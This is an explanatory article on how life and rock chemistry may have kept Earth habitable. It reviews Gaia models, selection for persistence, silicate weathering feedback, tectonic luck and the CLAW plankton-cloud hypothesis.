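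The second assumption matters because both groups live slightly away from their preferred levels. A mutant that preferred the regulated level would outgrow them, whether it raised or lowered the level. McDonald-Gibson and colleagues found that oscillations in the level seemed to protect regulation from mutations that would otherwise have destroyed it.

To test how much the result depended on the settings, Dyke ran each combination 100 times and measured the share of the rise in forcing over which the level stayed roughly constant. Without mutation, populations of 10,000 scored 99 per cent when the forcing rose over a million time steps, 90 per cent over 100,000, and zero over 10,000. These populations could produce the same total effect as smaller ones but took longer to change their composition. Populations of 1,000 scored 91 per cent even in the fastest runs. In the slowest runs, though,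 adding mutation cut their score from 99 to 58 per cent, because mutations had more time to undermine the regulation.

### Species chosen at random

The search does not require evolution. *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* (Dyke and Weaver, 2013) describes a model without mutation or competition. Each of its 100 species has a random preferred environmental level from 0 to 100 and a random effect that raises or lowers the level. Both traits are fixed. A species' abundance follows a bell curve around its preferred level, with a standard deviation of 5.

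Two random species have a one in four chance of forming a stabilising pair, since the one with the lower preference must raise the level and the other must lower it. With many species, the sum of their effects at each level varies irregularly above and below zero. Wherever the total passes from positive to negative as the level rises, life pushes the level up from below and down from above, so that level is stable.

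Dyke and Weaver showed that, once there are enough species, the expected number of stable levels depends on the ratio of the habitable range, *R*, to the width of the bell curves, *σ*. For one variable with no forcing, a standard formula for how often a random curve crosses zero gives

*R* / (2√2π*σ*)

With their values, this is about 2.3. Adding species does not change the figure, so a diverse community is no less likely to regulate than a simpler one. Some minimum diversity is still needed, and Dyke (2010) found that regulation in a similar model, *The Daisystat*, required about 20 kinds of organism.

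In Dyke and Weaver's runs, the level stayed nearly constant for long periods as the forcing increased, then jumped to a new value. As on Daisyworld, reducing the forcing slightly after a jump did not restore the old level.

Kirchner also objected that Daisyworld has only one environmental variable, whereas organisms on Earth affect many at once and often need incompatible things. The Daisystat can regulate four variables together and settle into a new steady state after a sudden shock. But regulation is easier in this model than it should be, because it adds up an organism's responses to the four variables, so a favourable acidity can make up for a lethal temperature. Dyke and Weaver instead required all the conditions to suit a species at once. The number of stable states then grew exponentially with the number of variables, but the chance that a system with a random start would stay within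 habitable limits on its way to one fell roughly linearly. Kirchner was therefore right that results from one variable do not carry over unchanged to several.

Dyke and Weaver also assumed that populations respond much faster than their environment changes. In a separate study of Daisyworld, *The importance of timescales for the emergence of environmental self-regulation*, Weaver and Dyke found that the planet switches sharply from a regulated state to a lifeless one when the star brightens faster than a critical rate, rather than losing regulation gradually as the rate increases.

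### From models to real microbes

These mechanisms might work in models but not on the Earth. Lenton and colleagues consider the question of why a living planet should be stable partly answered "in theory at least", but accept that researchers still have to show how much the mechanisms matter in reality. Showing that a mechanism is possible also doesn't refute measurements such as Kirchner's figures for carbon dioxide.

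In these models, organisms' by-products often stabilise the environment when the organisms have limited viability ranges, strong effects on their environment and fast enough responses, all of which biologists can measure. Before these models, critics could reasonably assume that such stabilisation would happen only by coincidence.

Experiments on microbes have given mixed results. Lenton and colleagues report that researchers have found alternative stable states in real communities that recycle nutrients, in line with the flask model. But Maull and colleagues cite cases of "ecological suicide", in which microbes keep changing the acidity around them until they die out.

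Acid in a closed flask remains after the microbes that made it have died, so their decline does not save them in the way a simple rein-control model would predict. In the worked example, the loss of warming life cools the planet because the warming disappears as soon as the life does. A by-product can regulate conditions through the number of organisms producing it only if something else removes it when they stop.

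Gases differ greatly in how long they stay in the atmosphere. Methane disappears within decades if its supply stops, so a fall in the number of microbes that make it would soon affect the climate. Oxygen lasts for millions of years, so if too much of it harmed the organisms that produce it, the harm would continue long after they had declined.

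## Selection among systems that persist but do not reproduce

Neither private advantage nor selection between communities can explain the regulation of a gas like oxygen, which mixes through the whole atmosphere. Lenton and colleagues look instead to *persistence selection*, the sorting of systems by how long they last. A planet that stays habitable for longer is more likely to be habitable at any given moment, whether or not it reproduces. Likewise, a climate state that lasts longer on a single planet is more likely to be the one present at any given moment.

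### A million planets

Suppose life begins on a million planets. On 1 per cent of them, its by-products happen to steady the climate, and the biosphere has a 10 per cent risk of dying out in each billion years. On the rest, the risk is 90 per cent. After four billion years, 6,561 of the steady biospheres (10,000 × 0.9⁴) and 99 of the others (990,000 × 0.1⁴) are left. The steady kind has gone from 1 per cent of all biospheres to more than 98 per cent of the survivors.

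The change comes entirely from deaths. There are fewer steady biospheres at the end than at the beginning, and none has become any safer, even though the death rate across all biospheres falls from 89 per cent in the first billion years to 20 per cent in the fourth.

Arwen Nicholson and others found a similar early cull in ExoGaia, a model they published in 2018. Its microbes change the climate by feeding on gases that warm or cool their planet. Some of the model planets had a *Gaian bottleneck*, in which life either died out quickly and left the planet uninhabitable, or kept the temperature within bounds and survived indefinitely. *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias* (Cowing 2025) applies the same idea to real planets, where most life may fail to regulate the climate quickly enough to counter runaway feedback. Inhabited planets could then be rare even though our galaxy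 has tens of billions of wet, rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars.

Sorting of this kind would explain why most old biospheres are stable, but not how any of them became stable. In the example, 10,000 biospheres were steady from the start by assumption. Lenton accepts this limit and argues that a tendency to acquire stabilising features needs a mechanism inside the biosphere.

### One planet that keeps starting again

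In the late 1940s W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, used four war-surplus bomb-navigation devices to build the "homeostat", a machine meant to keep four variables within set limits. Whenever the variables strayed outside those limits, the machine kept rewiring its own connections at random until it reached an arrangement that held them steady. Nobody had designed that arrangement, and it lasted because nothing triggered another change.

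Lenton and colleagues think the Earth may have become stable in a similar way, which they call *sequential selection*. Suppose a new kind of organism changes the climate for the worse. Life dwindles, and in a bad case the planet nearly freezes over, leaving a few survivors around hot springs. When conditions ease, a different mixture of organisms spreads and has different effects. The new state lasts if these effects stabilise the climate, but soon collapses if they destabilise it.

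If stable states last 100 million years and unstable ones 10 million, and each kind is equally likely after a collapse, the planet spends an average of 100 out of every 110 million years, or 91 per cent of its time, in stable states. A visitor arriving at a random date would very probably find it in one. If only one new state in ten were stable, the stable share would still be 53 per cent, but at one in a hundred it would fall to 9 per cent.

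In this example, the tenth stable state lasts no longer, on average, than the first. Lenton and colleagues therefore describe sequential selection as "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning it finds states good enough to last but cannot refine them.

It also needs luck, because life has to survive every collapse. Boyle asks why none of them killed everything, and points out that each additional collapse requires more luck. With the figures above, a state lasts 55 million years on average, so the planet goes through about 73 collapses in four billion years. If each carries a 1 per cent risk of total extinction, life has a 48 per cent chance of surviving them all, which falls to about 2 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent.

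In Lee Worden's 2010 "greenhouse world" model, which Lenton and colleagues summarise, all life eventually dies out. Organisms alter a well-mixed atmosphere and hence the planet's temperature, and they can adapt to any temperature. New species arrive from time to time. An unstable community typically loses species until a simpler, more stable one remains, but a newcomer may then destabilise that community and start the process again. Communities recover their stability between 10 and 30 times before a newcomer sets off a runaway series of extinctions that leaves nothing alive. At 55 million years per recovery, life would last at most about 1.7 billion years, less than half as long as it has lasted on Earth.

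### How Doolittle changed his mind

In 1981 Doolittle argued that natural selection could not produce Gaia, but by 2014 he thought that selection through survival alone might. As Hermida and Okasha (2025) explain in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, he imagined a population of potentially immortal individuals that change but neither reproduce nor compete. Some happen to acquire features that help them survive, and these features become more common among the survivors.

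This goes further than sorting a fixed set of planets. Suppose that none of the million biospheres is steady at first, but that any unsteady one that survives a billion years has a one in ten chance of becoming steady in that time. After four billion years about 8,200 biospheres survive, and 99 per cent of them are steady, even though none began with an advantage. But the odds of becoming steady stayed the same throughout, and each biosphere began with less than a 1 per cent chance of ending up both alive and steady.

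Doolittle claimed that the argument holds even for a single biosphere. Critics found that hard to accept, and in later work he looked for populations inside the biosphere that could undergo selection. In 2017, for example, he proposed that selection acts on the major chemical cycles and not on the species that carry them out, an idea he and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen summed up as "it's the song, not the singer".

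The nitrogen cycle is an example of a system that persists without reproducing. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, notes that the modern version has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species performing each step have changed a great deal. Any microbe that can perform a step can live by doing so. If one species dies out, another can take over its step, sometimes by picking up the necessary genes from an unrelated microbe. In Doolittle's terms, the cycle "recruits" its performers. Organisms perform the cycle again and again, and as long as it lasts, it favours the genes that keep it going. Doolittle argues that biologists would have to take the cycle into account to explain why those genes are so common.

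In his 2025 essay, Doolittle also applies the idea to life as a whole. The last universal common ancestor, from which all known organisms descend, was already fairly complex and must once have had rivals whose descendants all died out. Doolittle suspects that its own descendants had qualities as a group that helped them outlast the others, such as the ability to exchange genes and to eat one another. He compares them with bacteria in a laboratory vessel, where a mutation makes one cell's descendants differ in the temperature they prefer. The mutation is a handicap while the temperature is constant, because some of those descendants will grow badly, but if the temperature fluctuates, the varied family may outlast the uniform ones.

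Hermida and Okasha accept that such a contest would count as natural selection, but object that it came too early. Any rival families must have died out near the beginning of life's history, whereas most of the features the Gaia hypothesis is supposed to explain appeared much later. This seems to rule out the contest as an explanation for, say, the regulation of oxygen. Cycles are more promising candidates because new versions have kept appearing.

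### Rival nutrient cycles

Cycles are hard to treat as separate competitors because they overlap. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, simulated four species of microbe that convert an essential element between three chemical forms. Species A and B recycle the element through a short loop, while species C and D, together with B, recycle it through a longer one. Since both loops depend on B, they could equally be described as a single cycle with an extra branch.

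Boyle and colleagues count a loop as a separate competitor if it has a lasting climatic or chemical side effect that alters its chances of persisting. In their model, the by-products of A and B react with an isolated reservoir, which could stand for greenhouse gas trapped in ice. The climate stays the same until the whole reservoir has reacted. The reservoir's contents then escape at once, and climate feedbacks amplify the change. The new conditions stop species C from growing, which breaks the long loop and leaves the short one.

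The microbes in the winning loop need not be better at anything than those in the losing one. Each species contains some individuals that perform its conversion and others that don't, and natural selection may favour the performers equally strongly in both loops. Only the change in climate determines which loop wins. The outcome isn't good for life in general either. Recycling was greatest in the simulations without climatic feedback, and losing the long loop reduced the average amount of the element available, which Boyle and colleagues liken to a tragedy of the commons.

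The outcome depended on how slowly the climatic part of the model ran relative to the biological part. When it ran ten times more slowly, the short loop displaced the long one. When it ran twenty times more slowly, with every other setting unchanged, the by-products consumed less of the reservoir in each microbial generation, and both loops survived. Boyle and colleagues admit that this explanation is trivial within the model, but they argue more broadly that a by-product's eventual effect on the climate is a matter of chance, because the speed at which a climate responds has nothing to do with why microbes release the by-product. They compare this with mutation, which supplies natural selection with changes whether or not they will be useful.

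They see the same pattern in the rise of oxygen, when a loop of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and aerobic respiration displaced the loops that ran without oxygen.

The expected frequency of such takeovers is much less certain. A partnership between organisms and their surroundings has to arise, survive local natural selection, last long enough to affect the climate, and then gain from that effect, most realistically because it kills off competitors. Boyle and colleagues' best guess is that the combined probability is roughly 1 in 20. They therefore expect persistence selection to matter in rare upheavals, not in gradual refinement. They also concede that local natural selection will often favour traits that eventually destabilise the climate.

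The model gives Doolittle's idea a definite mechanism, but not one that tends towards regulation. A loop can outcompete its rivals by keeping conditions steady, but in the simulations it did so by ruining conditions for them.

### Stable periods that grow longer

In the simplest version of sequential selection, a planet starts over after each collapse. But real collapses leave survivors, whose genes and habits limit what can come next. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, tested how much this matters with the Tangled Nature model, a simulated ecosystem. In the model, species help or hinder one another at random and also raise or lower how many individuals the environment can support.

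The model was first run 1,000 times without mutation, starting each time with 500 individuals. The average population of the surviving runs rose over time, but only because runs with small populations were more likely to die out by chance, as in the example of the million planets. Next, each extinct ecosystem was replaced with a new random set of species. Extinctions became rarer as the runs went on, even though the replacements inherited nothing, because fragile ecosystems failed within a few thousand generations and were replaced until one lasted. A falling rate of collapse is therefore poor evidence that a biosphere has been accumulating better ways to regulate itself.

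With mutation switched on, a few abundant species that helped one another came to dominate, alongside many rare ones. Now and then a mutant broke into the dominant group and the whole community abruptly reorganised, but this became less frequent over time, and in most runs the community survived to the end. Population and diversity rose with the logarithm of time, so they gained about as much between generations 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000.

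Arthur and Nicholson trace this to crowding. A mutant can establish itself only if it grows well despite the competition, which is harder when the existing population is larger. When one succeeds, the next dominant group forms from whatever species remain, and a large population leaves more of them. The rare species act as a memory, and on Earth dormant microbes could play the same part, since researchers have revived some after thousands or even millions of years. Pockets of tolerable climate where species survive a bad period could also do this, as could genes that pass between unrelated microbes.

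Memory would ease Boyle's difficulty about luck. Suppose that the first stable period lasts 10 million years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. There would then be eight collapses in four billion years instead of 73. If each collapse carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, life's chance of surviving them all rises from about 2 per cent to 66 per cent.

The evidence that memory has this effect is weaker than it first appears. Boyle objects that the argument assumes that diversity makes ecosystems more stable, which ecologists have disputed for decades, and Hermida and Okasha also think the connection is less straightforward than it looks. Also, in Arthur and Nicholson's own results, the species that persisted tended to improve their environment, but this benefit did not clearly increase over time. Stability grew mainly because species supported one another, rather than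 because the climate improved.

Lenton proposes looking for the effect on other planets. As a star brightens, the zone in which a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outwards. If biospheres die young, they should be spread evenly across this zone. If they prolong their lives, many should lie near its inner edge, and some even closer to the star, where a lifeless planet would already be too hot. Such a pattern would be strong evidence that life can keep planets habitable. It would not show whether the biospheres had become more stable with age or whether the unstable ones had merely died, because the million planets of the first example would produce much the same pattern.

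### Does it count as natural selection?

Hermida and Okasha criticise Doolittle, but they agree with him that selection needs neither reproduction nor competition, and that a by-product can acquire a function. Suppose that selection favours animals that travel far from their birthplace before breeding, because this avoids inbreeding. Their species will come to occupy a wide area as a by-product. But if widespread species die out less often, wide ranges will become more common among species for that reason, and a wide range will then have a function for the species.

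Whether a difference in survival counts as selection among species depends on why the feature goes with survival. If grey squirrels replace red ones because each grey squirrel is better at finding food, the survival of the grey species is only a consequence of selection among individuals, which Hermida and Okasha call *sorting*. If asexual species die out because they lack the variety to cope with sudden change, the advantage belongs to the sexual species as a whole, and this is real selection among species.

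A biosphere could acquire adaptations in the same way only if it belonged to a population of biospheres. Hermida and Okasha explain why with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A school class may be full of gifted musicians because every child had years of lessons, or because the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children, but not how any of them learned to play. Natural selection works like the exam, by changing which individuals make up a population. Sequential selection is more like the lessons, since the same Earth changes over time. Selection among planets also resembles the exam, so it explains the make-up of the surviving population but not the Earth's own regulation.

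They add that nobody could tell selection from luck in a population of one. If a coin slightly biased towards heads lands heads once, we cannot tell whether the bias was responsible. Similarly, a biosphere with a stabilising feature may have survived because of that feature or by luck. This is a serious problem for claims about the Earth's survival as a whole, but less so for sequential selection, where there are several stable periods and several collapses to compare. Even these are few, and no two began from the same conditions.

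Arthur and Wilkinson think the dispute over the word "Darwinian" is a distraction. Doolittle wanted to show that Gaia could be "a legitimate Darwinian claim", but they argue that stretching the theory of natural selection to fit will not win over the biologists he hopes to persuade. Whether persistence explains any feature of the Earth does not depend on what biologists call it. They also complain that Doolittle says almost nothing about the physical environment and neglects the models. He says he has "mathphobia", and his vessel of competing bacteria is a thought experiment, although Williams and Lenton had simulated a very similar system, the flask model, years before.

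Arthur and Wilkinson are right about the label, and Hermida and Okasha themselves allow that an explanation can have merit without being Darwinian. But the argument about the word began with a real difference. If persistence can only preserve what chance supplies, it is a far weaker explanation than natural selection, which can build an eye from many small improvements.

### Keeping a regulator and building one

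Arthur proposes that any system, even one without a population, can develop complex features through persistence if it meets three conditions. Its features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble the previous one in how long it lasts. He calls this process *cumulative selection* and treats natural selection as one case of it.

His main illustration is a lock with 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase. If each wheel instead stays put once it shows the right letter, this single lock reaches the phrase without reproducing, in about ten minutes if the letters must come right in a fixed order and about a minute and a half if they can come right in any order.

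By this standard, sorting a million unchanging planets builds nothing. Arthur compares it to pouring gravel through ever finer meshes, where the small stones that reach the bottom were small to begin with. Sequential selection meets the standard with memory but not without it, because without memory each collapse randomizes every feature again. If a system needs *L* features and has a probability *p* of gaining any given one at each attempt, it needs on average *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) attempts when the features must come in a fixed order, and roughly (ln *L* + 0.58)/*p* when they can come in any order.

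The planet that needs ten features to regulate itself well, with a one in ten chance of getting each, would need ten billion attempts to get them all at once. If it keeps the features it has, it needs 91 attempts when they must come in a fixed order, or about 29 when they can come in any order. But an attempt on a planet takes much longer than a second. If every attempt is a collapse, and collapses come 55 million years apart, 91 attempts take five billion years and 29 take 1.6 billion.

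Memory also slows the search that it makes possible. A planet whose stable periods keep doubling has only eight collapses in four billion years. In that time it would gain nearly six of the ten features on average if they could come in any order, but only about one if the order were fixed. These figures are too low in one respect, because they exclude stabilising by-products that organisms can acquire as they evolve between collapses. The slowing is harmless for the lock, but it matters for a planet, which has to finish before its star destroys it. Arthur nonetheless regards it as harmless, because cumulative search still beats blind search by a wide margin.

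The more important assumption is that each correct wheel stays in place. On the lock, somebody recognises a correct letter and stops the wheel. A planet keeps a new feature only if that feature, on its own, makes the planet's present state last longer. Half of a feedback loop may do nothing or do harm, and in either case selection for persistence would not preserve it while the other half evolves. Natural selection among organisms faces a similar difficulty with half-formed organs, but it acts on vast populations with short generations, which give it many more chances to overcome the difficulty.

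Selection for persistence can therefore retain a regulator and, given some memory, can probably accumulate a modest number of feedbacks, provided that each is useful without the others. Ordinary natural selection has to supply the organisms that produce them. Selection for persistence does not explain well a regulator with many parts that work only in combination. The nitrogen feedback in the sea avoids this problem because nitrogen fixers would gain and lose ground in the same way even if the Earth had no other stabilising process.

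## Whether life, rock chemistry or luck kept Earth habitable

Feedbacks that arise as by-products of life, and last because they stabilize the climate, could have kept the Earth habitable. Whether they did is a question about the planet's history. Chemical reactions between rain and rock may instead have regulated the climate with little help from life, or the Earth may have been lucky.

The carbon in Earth's air, water, soils and living things turns over in about 100,000 years, so the climate can change quickly by geological standards. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, cites a 1990s calculation that a lasting 25 per cent imbalance between gains and losses of carbon would freeze the oceans within a few million years if losses were larger, or boil them away within a few tens of millions if gains were larger. Yet Earth seems to have had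 liquid water for three or four billion years, whereas Mars, which also shows signs of ancient water, is now frozen.

| Explanation | What the Earth's past should show | What other planets should show |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Stability that depends on which organisms were alive and what they did | Living planets that are temperate where a lifeless one would be too hot or too cold |
| Rock chemistry | Recovery over hundreds of thousands of years, whichever organisms were alive | Temperate planets without life |
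| Luck | Narrow escapes, and slow drifts that nothing corrected | Many planets that began like the Earth and then froze or overheated |

These explanations are compatible. Rock chemistry could supply most of the regulation, organisms could strengthen or weaken it, and the planet could still have needed luck to avoid a shock too large for either to counteract. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

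### How weathering regulates temperature

The main explanation that doesn't rely on life is that the slow dissolving of rock controls the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Walker, Hays and Kasting proposed this in *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* (1981).

Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rainwater to make a weak acid. The acid attacks silicate minerals, which make up most of the Earth's crust, and frees calcium and magnesium. Rivers carry these to the sea, where they combine with dissolved carbon to form carbonate minerals such as limestone. In the simplest case, the reactions add up to

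CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

The carbon stays in the limestone until the Earth's moving plates carry it down into the hot interior. There the reaction reverses, and volcanoes return the carbon to the air as carbon dioxide.

Silicate weathering is a negative feedback on climate that doesn't require life. Silicates dissolve faster in warmth, and a warmer planet has more rain. If the planet warms, weathering removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes supply it, so the greenhouse effect weakens and the planet cools. If the planet cools, weathering slows while volcanoes keep emitting carbon dioxide, which builds up until the planet warms again.

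Walker and colleagues estimated its strength from river chemistry and from laboratory experiments on feldspar, a common silicate. Their formula for the global rate of weathering, *W*, is

*W*/*W*₀ = (*P*/*P*₀)⁰·³ × exp(Δ*T*/13.7)

*P* is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the air, Δ*T* is the difference in degrees from today's average temperature, and the subscript zero marks today's values. One degree of warming speeds up weathering by about 7.6 per cent. Volcanoes could double the carbon in the air and sea in only 400,000 years, so in the long run weathering must remove carbon as fast as volcanoes supply it. If that supply stays constant, weathering must return to today's rate, where *W*/*W*₀ is 1. A planet ten degrees colder than today's would therefore need about 11 times as much carbon dioxide in its air to keep weathering at that rate.

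This regulation is only partial. According to the 1981 equations, if the sun were 25 per cent dimmer and nothing else changed, the planet would be 36 degrees colder than today without the feedback and 18 degrees colder with it. The feedback would raise carbon dioxide to about 80 times its present level, but the average temperature would still be below freezing. If volcanoes also released carbon dioxide at twice today's rate, the planet would be only about 11 degrees colder than today, just above freezing. Walker and colleagues therefore wrote that their mechanism could not solve the problem of the faint young sun by itself. They suggested that more active volcanoes, less land and sparser vegetation might account for the rest of the warmth.

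Past temperatures provide some evidence for a feedback of this kind. In 2022 Constantin Arnscheidt and Daniel Rothman of MIT compared how much the Earth's temperature had changed over periods of different lengths during the past 66 million years. Random changes accumulate if nothing opposes them, so temperature swings should be larger over longer periods. The swings stopped growing over periods of about 4,000 to 400,000 years, which is similar to the timescale on which silicate weathering should act, according to Ocean News' *Earth Can Regulate Its Own Temperature Over Millennia, New Study Finds*. Over longer periods they grew again, with no sign of damping, so Arnscheidt and Rothman allowed that chance might still have helped keep the Earth habitable.

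Tyrrell is less convinced. He notes that weathering does not seem to have slowed as the climate cooled over the same 66 million years. This is weak evidence against the feedback, because weathering should stay constant if volcanoes supply carbon dioxide at a constant rate. He also notes that some researchers credit the recovery from a hot spell about 56 million years ago to the burial of organic carbon rather than weathering. If they are right, life helped regulate the climate then.

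### How life speeds up weathering

Roots and rotting plants release carbon dioxide, so the air in soil holds more than ten times as much of it as the air above. A tenfold increase in carbon dioxide makes weathering about twice as fast, according to the 1981 formula. Acids from living and decaying matter may speed up weathering further.

If organisms speed up weathering at every temperature, it removes more carbon dioxide than volcanoes supply, and the planet cools until removal and supply balance again. By the same equations, if the organisms disappeared, the planet would warm by about 3 degrees if they had doubled the rate of weathering, and by about 15 if they had raised it tenfold. Weathering would still oppose further temperature changes, because the feedback comes from the effect of temperature on the reactions. Organisms that speed up weathering by a fixed factor therefore change the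 temperature at which the planet settles but do not regulate it.

Lovelock and Watson proposed in 1982 that life controls the Earth's temperature over the long term by controlling carbon dioxide. Plants would help to regulate temperature if their effect on weathering increased as the planet warmed. They do grow better on a warmer, wetter planet, up to a point, and more plants mean faster weathering. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that their river data might include some of this effect, since silicates dissolve fastest in the warm, wet places where plants grow best. Part of the effect that looks like rock chemistry may therefore be biological.

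### A model of the Earth without life

*A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lifeless Earth from 50 million years after the solar system formed to the present day. The model links the core, mantle, crust, ocean and atmosphere, and its sun brightens by about 45 per cent over that time. Volcanoes and weathering exchange carbon much as in the 1981 scheme, but seawater also reacts with sea-floor rock. The planet's average temperature stays between 12 and 24 °C. Carbon dioxide peaks early at about 1 bar, roughly today's total atmospheric pressure, and then falls to its pre-industrial level, less than a three-thousandth of that.

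After 4.5 billion years, 17 of 19 properties of the model planet match measurements of the pre-industrial Earth within their uncertainty. The other two concern the ocean, which is slightly too alkaline (pH 8.28 instead of 8.18) and holds somewhat too much dissolved carbon dioxide. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable.

The match is less impressive than it sounds. Eleven of the 19 properties describe the Earth's interior and magnetic field, and the modellers chose 16 starting conditions and constants to fit the interior. They also adjusted the release of carbon by volcanoes to reproduce pre-industrial carbon dioxide, and the clouds to reproduce pre-industrial temperature, so reaching the right final temperature does not test the model. The adjusted clouds cover only 8 per cent of the modelled planet, and the planet reflects about 20 per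 cent of incoming sunlight, compared with 29 per cent for the real Earth.

The modellers did not tune the model to keep the temperature moderate along the way, so that result is more informative. They did not check it against the early Earth, however, because conditions then are so uncertain. The model also assumes that plates have moved throughout the planet's history, and it cannot simulate the planet entering or leaving a global glaciation.

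The supposedly lifeless model still includes some effects of life. Its weathering rates come from today's continents, where plants and microbes speed up the reactions. Field estimates of how much they do so differ by a factor of nearly 100, and nobody can settle the matter by direct comparison because no site on Earth is truly lifeless. Organisms also make most of the carbonate in today's oceans. In the laboratory, calcite, the main mineral in limestone, forms 100 to 100,000 times more slowly without them. Calcite can also form without organisms in nature, since ancient sea floors have beds a metre thick that grew directly from seawater. But nobody yet knows whether a lifeless ocean could form enough carbonate to run the whole cycle.

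The study suggests that Earth could have stayed habitable without life, which counts against the view that life was necessary. It can't show how much life contributed on a planet where both life and rock chemistry affected the climate.

### Continents that drift and feedbacks that clash

Weathering depends on fresh rock because rain gradually leaches the reactive minerals from soil, and warmth then does much less to speed up the removal of carbon dioxide. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025) studied this problem in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, using DISKWORLD, a model in which round continents drift at random over a lifeless planet. Where two continents overlap, mountains rise and expose new minerals, while the soil everywhere else ages. A run fails if the average temperature reaches 40 °C, too hot for most complex life, or falls to 0 °C, where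 the modellers assume that ice spreads over the whole planet.

| Conditions in the model | Runs that stayed habitable |
|---|---|
| Collisions are the only source of fresh minerals | 16% |
| Old soils also keep a small supply, as from dust and erosion | 95% |
| The same, with a brightening sun and declining volcanic activity | 32% |
| The same, with sea-floor weathering that responds to temperature and acidity | 97% |

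Most of the planets that overheated did so after colliding continents had separated and their soils had aged. Others froze when continents collided and drifted towards the rainy equator, where weathering removed carbon dioxide too quickly. A planet's survival may therefore depend on where its continents happen to drift, so an explanation based on rock chemistry can include a good deal of luck.

The last row of the table is encouraging but uncertain, because the model has weathering on the sea floor respond four or five times as strongly to a degree of warming as weathering on land does, and geologists have not measured the sea floor's response well. Coy and colleagues also let soils on land run out of minerals, but not the sea floor. The model makes planets look too fragile in one respect, because it counts a frozen planet as a failure even though the Earth seems to have recovered from global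 or nearly global ice more than once.

Adding a stabilising feedback doesn't always make a climate steadier. In *When Stabilizing Feedbacks Wreak Havoc in Habitable Planets*, Langbert, Apai and Malhotra (2026) started with three processes: warm planets radiate more heat, ice reflects sunlight, and weathering removes carbon dioxide. They added an unspecified fourth feedback and varied its strength and the temperature at which it acts. In 10.4 per cent of 35,864 simulations the climate was chaotic, meaning that almost identical starting points led to very different histories. The share rose to 25.6 per cent when the added feedback was strongly stabilising and acted near the freezing point of water.

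This happens because spreading ice amplifies cooling over the same few degrees where the added feedback strongly opposes it, so the climate may cross the freezing range repeatedly without settling. When the added feedback acted at other temperatures, the climate generally reached a steady state or a regular cycle. A chaotic climate can still be habitable, since its temperature may stay within bounds. The added feedback could be biological, so organisms that oppose temperature changes may not make the climate steadier.

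### Plankton and clouds

In 1987, Robert Charlson, Lovelock, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren made the best-known proposal for a climate feedback through life, called the CLAW hypothesis after their initials. Many plankton make a sulphur compound that breaks down into dimethyl sulphide, a gas that forms sulphate particles in the atmosphere. Water vapour condenses on these particles to make cloud droplets.

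Extra particles in a cloud divide the same water among more, smaller droplets, whose larger total surface reflects more sunlight. Doubling the number of droplets increases their total surface by about 26 per cent, because the surface grows with the cube root of the number. If plankton release more sulphur when the sea is warmer or sunnier, the clouds brighten and cool the sea, which is a negative feedback. Charlson and colleagues estimated that about twice as many cloud-forming particles would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Plankton that cheat by not making the sulphur compound need not be a problem, because plankton appear to use it in their own cells, for instance to cope with salt, and any effect on clouds would be a by-product.

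Most of the evidence since then has counted against the hypothesis. Antarctic ice preserves traces of sulphur from plankton, and Michel Legrand and colleagues reported in 1991 that one core held more of it from the last ice age than from the warm period that followed. If plankton release more sulphur when the planet is cold, their effect on clouds cools it further. Later cores suggested that emissions around Antarctica had changed little between cold and warm periods, which would leave almost no feedback in either direction.

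Clouds also respond less to plankton than the hypothesis requires, because sea spray, dust and pollution supply many other particles. Matthew Woodhouse and colleagues calculated in 2010 that 1 per cent more dimethyl sulphide would increase the number of cloud-forming particles by only about 0.02 per cent in the northern hemisphere and 0.07 per cent in the southern. If the effect stayed proportional, doubling the gas would add 2 per cent and 7 per cent, far short of the doubling of particles in the 1987 estimate. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed the research in *Nature* in 2011 and concluded that the hypothesis should be retired.

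Sulphur from plankton affects clouds, especially in the clean air over the Southern Ocean, so researchers still study it. But there is no good evidence that it regulates the Earth's temperature.

### When life made the climate worse

Oxygen began to accumulate in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Before then, methane from microbes may have helped to keep the planet warm, by 5 to 10 degrees in some models. Oxygen destroys methane, so photosynthesis would have weakened the greenhouse effect as it added oxygen to the air. Ice reached low latitudes at around that time. Tyrrell attributes extreme glaciations both to the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and to the much later spread of the first forests. Oxygen is a plausible cause of the early glaciations, but this is not settled, partly because geologists cannot date every glaciation precisely enough to be sure that the oxygen came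 first.

At least two more very severe glaciations occurred between about 720 and 635 million years ago. Researchers disagree about what caused them and whether the whole ocean froze. Some algae that needed sunlight survived, which suggests that parts of the surface stayed habitable.

Walker and colleagues had already explained how a frozen planet could recover. Weathering nearly stops under ice, but volcanoes continue to release carbon dioxide. At today's rate they would add 1 bar of it in 20 million years, and the greenhouse effect should melt the ice. If the great glaciations ended this way, and if life helped to cause some of them, then rock chemistry reversed life's effect on the climate in those cases.

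The ice ages of the past million years involved smaller changes, but biological feedbacks again seem to have made them worse. Slow variations in the Earth's orbit set their timing but barely changed the total sunlight the planet received. Spreading ice and falling greenhouse gas levels amplified the cooling. Carbon dioxide fell from about 280 parts per million in warm periods to about 180 at the coldest times, partly because plankton carried more carbon into the deep ocean. Methane fell too, as wetlands produced less. Kirchner has used such cases to argue that biological feedbacks are often destabilising.

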